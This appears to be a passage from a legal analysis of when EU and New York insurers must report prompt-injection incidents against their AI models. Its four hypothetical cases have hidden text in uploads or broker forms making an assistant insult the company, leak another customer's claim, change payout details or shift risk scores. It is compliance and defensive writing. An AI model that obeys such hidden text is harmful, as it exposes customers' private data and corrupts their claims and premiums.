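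Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company is aware of a breach as soon as an outsider reports receiving a customer's data by mistake and supplies evidence. If the company detects a possible intrusion into its network, it becomes aware when it checks and confirms that personal data has been compromised. An automated alert could fit either example, depending on what it contains.

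| Signal | What it establishes | Prudent treatment under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags a message | Only that the message looked suspicious | Check automatically whether the session touched personal data |
| The assistant also opened a stranger's file | A disclosure may have occurred | Have a person investigate at once; the 72 hours have probably not started |
| The logs show that a stranger's claim reached the user | A disclosure occurred | Count 72 hours from the alert |
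| A customer sends a screenshot of a stranger's claim | A disclosure occurred | Count 72 hours from the message's arrival |
| The provider reports a breach of the insurer's data | A breach occurred | Count 72 hours from the provider's notice |

The third row is open to dispute. The software may have recorded the leak on Friday night, while nobody read the alert until Monday. The company could argue that it didn't know about the leak until then, and the guidance does not specify whether information held only by software counts as the company's knowledge. But the authorities expect companies to have processes that bring breaches to the right person promptly, so it is safer to count the reporting time from the alert when the alert itself contains the evidence.

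The authorities allow a short investigation before a company counts as aware, and they set no limit in hours, but they expect the preliminary work to be finished soon after the first alert in most cases. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* concludes that a company probably cannot delay the start of the 72 hours while it investigates and assesses the risk. The insurer should therefore assess the risk to customers within the 72 hours, not before they begin.

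A US insurer needs to record several timestamps for the same event because its reporting deadlines start at different points. The HIPAA deadline runs from discovery, the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) deadline from when the insurer determines that an incident has occurred, and the SEC filing deadline from when it determines that the incident is material. A log entry containing only "incident confirmed, Tuesday" would not establish all three times.

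### What the insurer and its provider need to tell each other

The insurer and its provider each have only part of the evidence, and the law requires them to share only some of it. A provider that is the insurer's processor must report personal data breaches to the insurer, but the GDPR sets no deadline in hours. Their contract must also require the provider to help the insurer meet its security and breach-notification duties. Neither rule covers an injection that worked without compromising personal data.

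Intermediaries add delay. If a provider has 24 hours to tell the vendor that built an assistant, and the vendor has another 24 to tell the insurer, the insurer may not hear of an attack for two days. The insurer's own 72 hours to report would normally start only then, but the attacker would have had two more days to use the technique.

NIST recommends that supplier contracts cover the disclosure of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. OWASP suggests specifying who at the customer should receive a notice, under what conditions and how quickly. For an insurer's assistant, useful terms would include:

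- A deadline in hours for reporting breaches, which also binds any vendor in between.
- Notice of a reproduced technique that works against the insurer's model or configuration, even if no data leaked.
- Access to the provider's records of the insurer's own requests, including model versions and guardrail results, and a minimum retention period.
- Notice before a model or guardrail changes, or a way to keep the old version available for testing.
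- Permission for the insurer to give details of an attack to regulators and affected companies despite confidentiality clauses.

The insurer should take on duties in return. When it finds a working injection, it can remove customers' data and send the provider the hidden text, the version numbers and how often the attack worked. The provider can then search for the technique across its service and ask other affected deployers to check for harm.

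A small deployer may have to accept a provider's standard terms, but it can reduce its dependence on them by logging everything that passes between its application and the model.

### Outcomes for two insurers

The outcomes below are for two hypothetical large insurers. One operates in several EU countries and is subject to DORA. The other is listed in New York, is licensed by DFS and has health insurance customers covered by HIPAA. Each built its scoring system on another company's model and uses it under its own name.

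| Event | EU insurer | New York insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A: insult | No report | No report |
| B: another customer's claim | Data protection authority within 72 hours of awareness; the claim's owner without undue delay if the risk is high | DFS within 72 hours of determination; the claim's owner and state authorities within 30 days of discovery; health department in the yearly report |
| C: changed payout details | Data protection authority within 72 hours; the customer without undue delay if the risk is high; DORA notice only if the incident is major | Probably no outside report |
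| D: shifted risk scores, in December 2026 | Probably a DORA notice within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness; probably a GDPR notice within 72 hours; no AI Act report | Probably an internal record only |
| D: the same event after 2 December 2027 | The same notices, and possibly an AI Act report within 15 days of awareness | Probably an internal record only |

### Event A: the insult

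The decision depends on whether the conversation contained anything besides the insult, so the insurer should check which files and tools the assistant used before the customer took the screenshot. If it used none, no personal data were compromised and no service stopped.

For the EU insurer, an insult is not an incident under DORA, even if the press reports it. In New York, lawyers could disagree about whether making a chatbot insult its owner is "misuse" of an information system. Even if it is, the event would almost certainly fall below the thresholds for reporting to DFS or the SEC.

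If the screenshot also showed another customer's name and diagnosis, both insurers would have to treat the event much like event B.

### Event B: another customer's claim

Suppose the claim contains a diagnosis and, in the New York insurer's case, a social security number. The deciding facts are that someone with no right to the answer received it and could read it. The risk depends partly on whether the recipient planted the hidden text, since a thief is more likely to misuse the claim than an innocent customer who uploaded a garage's invoice.

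The EU insurer has a personal data breach and should plan to notify the authority within 72 hours. It should probably tell the claimant as well, because the diagnosis makes a high risk more likely. The main disagreement is over whether the incident is major under DORA. One leaked claim would not normally make it major, but a lawyer could argue that hijacking an assistant with access to every claim was malicious unauthorised access. If that argument succeeded and the attack affected a critical service, the insurer would have to send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major.

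The small scale of the leak makes little difference to the New York insurer's first deadline. HIPAA and state law allow longer, but owing notice to another government body also triggers DFS's 72-hour deadline. The insurer must notify state authorities because of the social security number, so the 72-hour deadline applies even if a yearly HIPAA submission does not count as such a notice.

If an output guardrail had blocked the answer and no tool had sent the claim elsewhere, no unauthorized person would have received the data, and neither insurer would normally owe a report. They would still have found a working injection to send to the provider.

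### Event C: the changed payout details

The insurer needs to know whose login the attacker used, what the attacker saw, and whether the payment left before staff restored the correct account. It also needs to know whether customers could use the phone or website while the assistant was off.

Suppose a customer calls the EU insurer at 9:00 on Monday to say she did not request the change. Her call gives the insurer a reason to investigate. At 10:00, staff find the altered record and the conversation that caused it, and stop the assistant until 16:00. The insurer is aware of a personal data breach by 10:00 and has until 10:00 on Thursday to notify the authority. It should tell the customer without undue delay if the risk to her is high, for example because her payout has gone to a thief. If staff restored the details before any payment, the insurer could argue that a risk to her was now unlikely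 and that it needed only an internal record.

The six-hour stoppage may meet DORA's two-hour duration threshold, but lawyers could disagree about whether the assistant supports a critical or important function when customers have other ways to claim. Even if the stoppage meets that threshold, the incident must also meet a second one. Losses above €100,000 across several payouts would meet it. The insurer would then have four hours from classifying the incident as major to send its first notice.

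The New York insurer would probably not have to report a single changed payout. A six-hour loss of one chat service is unlikely to materially harm the insurer's operations, and one diverted payment is unlikely to be important to investors. HIPAA would require the insurer to document the unauthorised change if the record was electronic health information.

It is less certain whether New York's breach law applies. Alteration can suggest that somebody accessed private information, but the attacker may have entered a new account number without seeing the old one. If the logs showed that the assistant had displayed the customer's social security number, the insurer would have to notify her and the state authorities, and then DFS as well. For the EU insurer, the GDPR result would reverse if the attacker had seen nothing and a second identity check had stopped the change before the system saved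 it.

### Event D: the shifted risk scores

Suppose the hidden text came in a form that one broker supplied over several weeks. The insurer has to find out how much each score changed, whether it replaced an earlier score, and whether anybody used it to set a premium or reject an application. It also has to establish that the text caused the changes, which requires the original papers and the version of the model that processed them.

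Under the broad reading of the GDPR, the false scores are altered personal data. Wrong premiums for several hundred people create a plausible risk of economic harm, so the insurer should notify the authority within 72 hours and tell the applicants if the risk is high. Under the narrow reading, the insurer would have to correct an applicant's first score but not report it.

DORA may impose an earlier deadline. If the forms arrived over several weeks, the incident lasted more than 24 hours before anyone noticed it, which would meet one threshold. The loss of integrity could meet a second if it impaired the insurer's ability to price risk or comply with its regulatory duties. Underwriting probably counts as a critical service. The insurer's best counterargument is that the forms arrived through a normal channel and the software ran as designed, so nobody compromised the security of its systems.

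In December 2026, the insurer has no AI Act report to make because its scoring system does not yet count as high-risk. A system introduced before 2 December 2027 remains exempt after that date unless the insurer significantly changes its design. For a new or redesigned system, the insurer is a provider and may have to report the event to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it.

The insurer is subject to DORA, so it would have to report only an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether the false scores infringed applicants' rights, and whether several hundred people are enough to meet the large-scale condition in the European Commission's draft guidance. If the insurer had bought the scoring system instead, it would have 24 hours under the draft to inform the provider.

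The New York insurer would probably keep only an internal record, since no unauthorized person received the applications and HIPAA's definition of a breach does not list alteration. It would have to reconsider if the scores materially affected its operations or finances. A lawyer could argue that several hundred mispriced policies are material for a small insurer, but the argument is less convincing for the large one assumed here.

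The likely result for the EU insurer would reverse if an underwriter had reassessed every application without the score before the company made an offer. The false scores would then not have affected anyone's premium, and the risk to applicants would probably be too low for a GDPR notice. The grounds for a DORA notice would also be much weaker, and there would be no infringement to report under the AI Act. The result for the New York insurer would reverse if the hidden text had also sent 500 applicants' medical details to an outside address. The insurer would then have to notify the health department and the applicants within 60 days of discovery, and DFS within 72 hours of determining that the incident was reportable.
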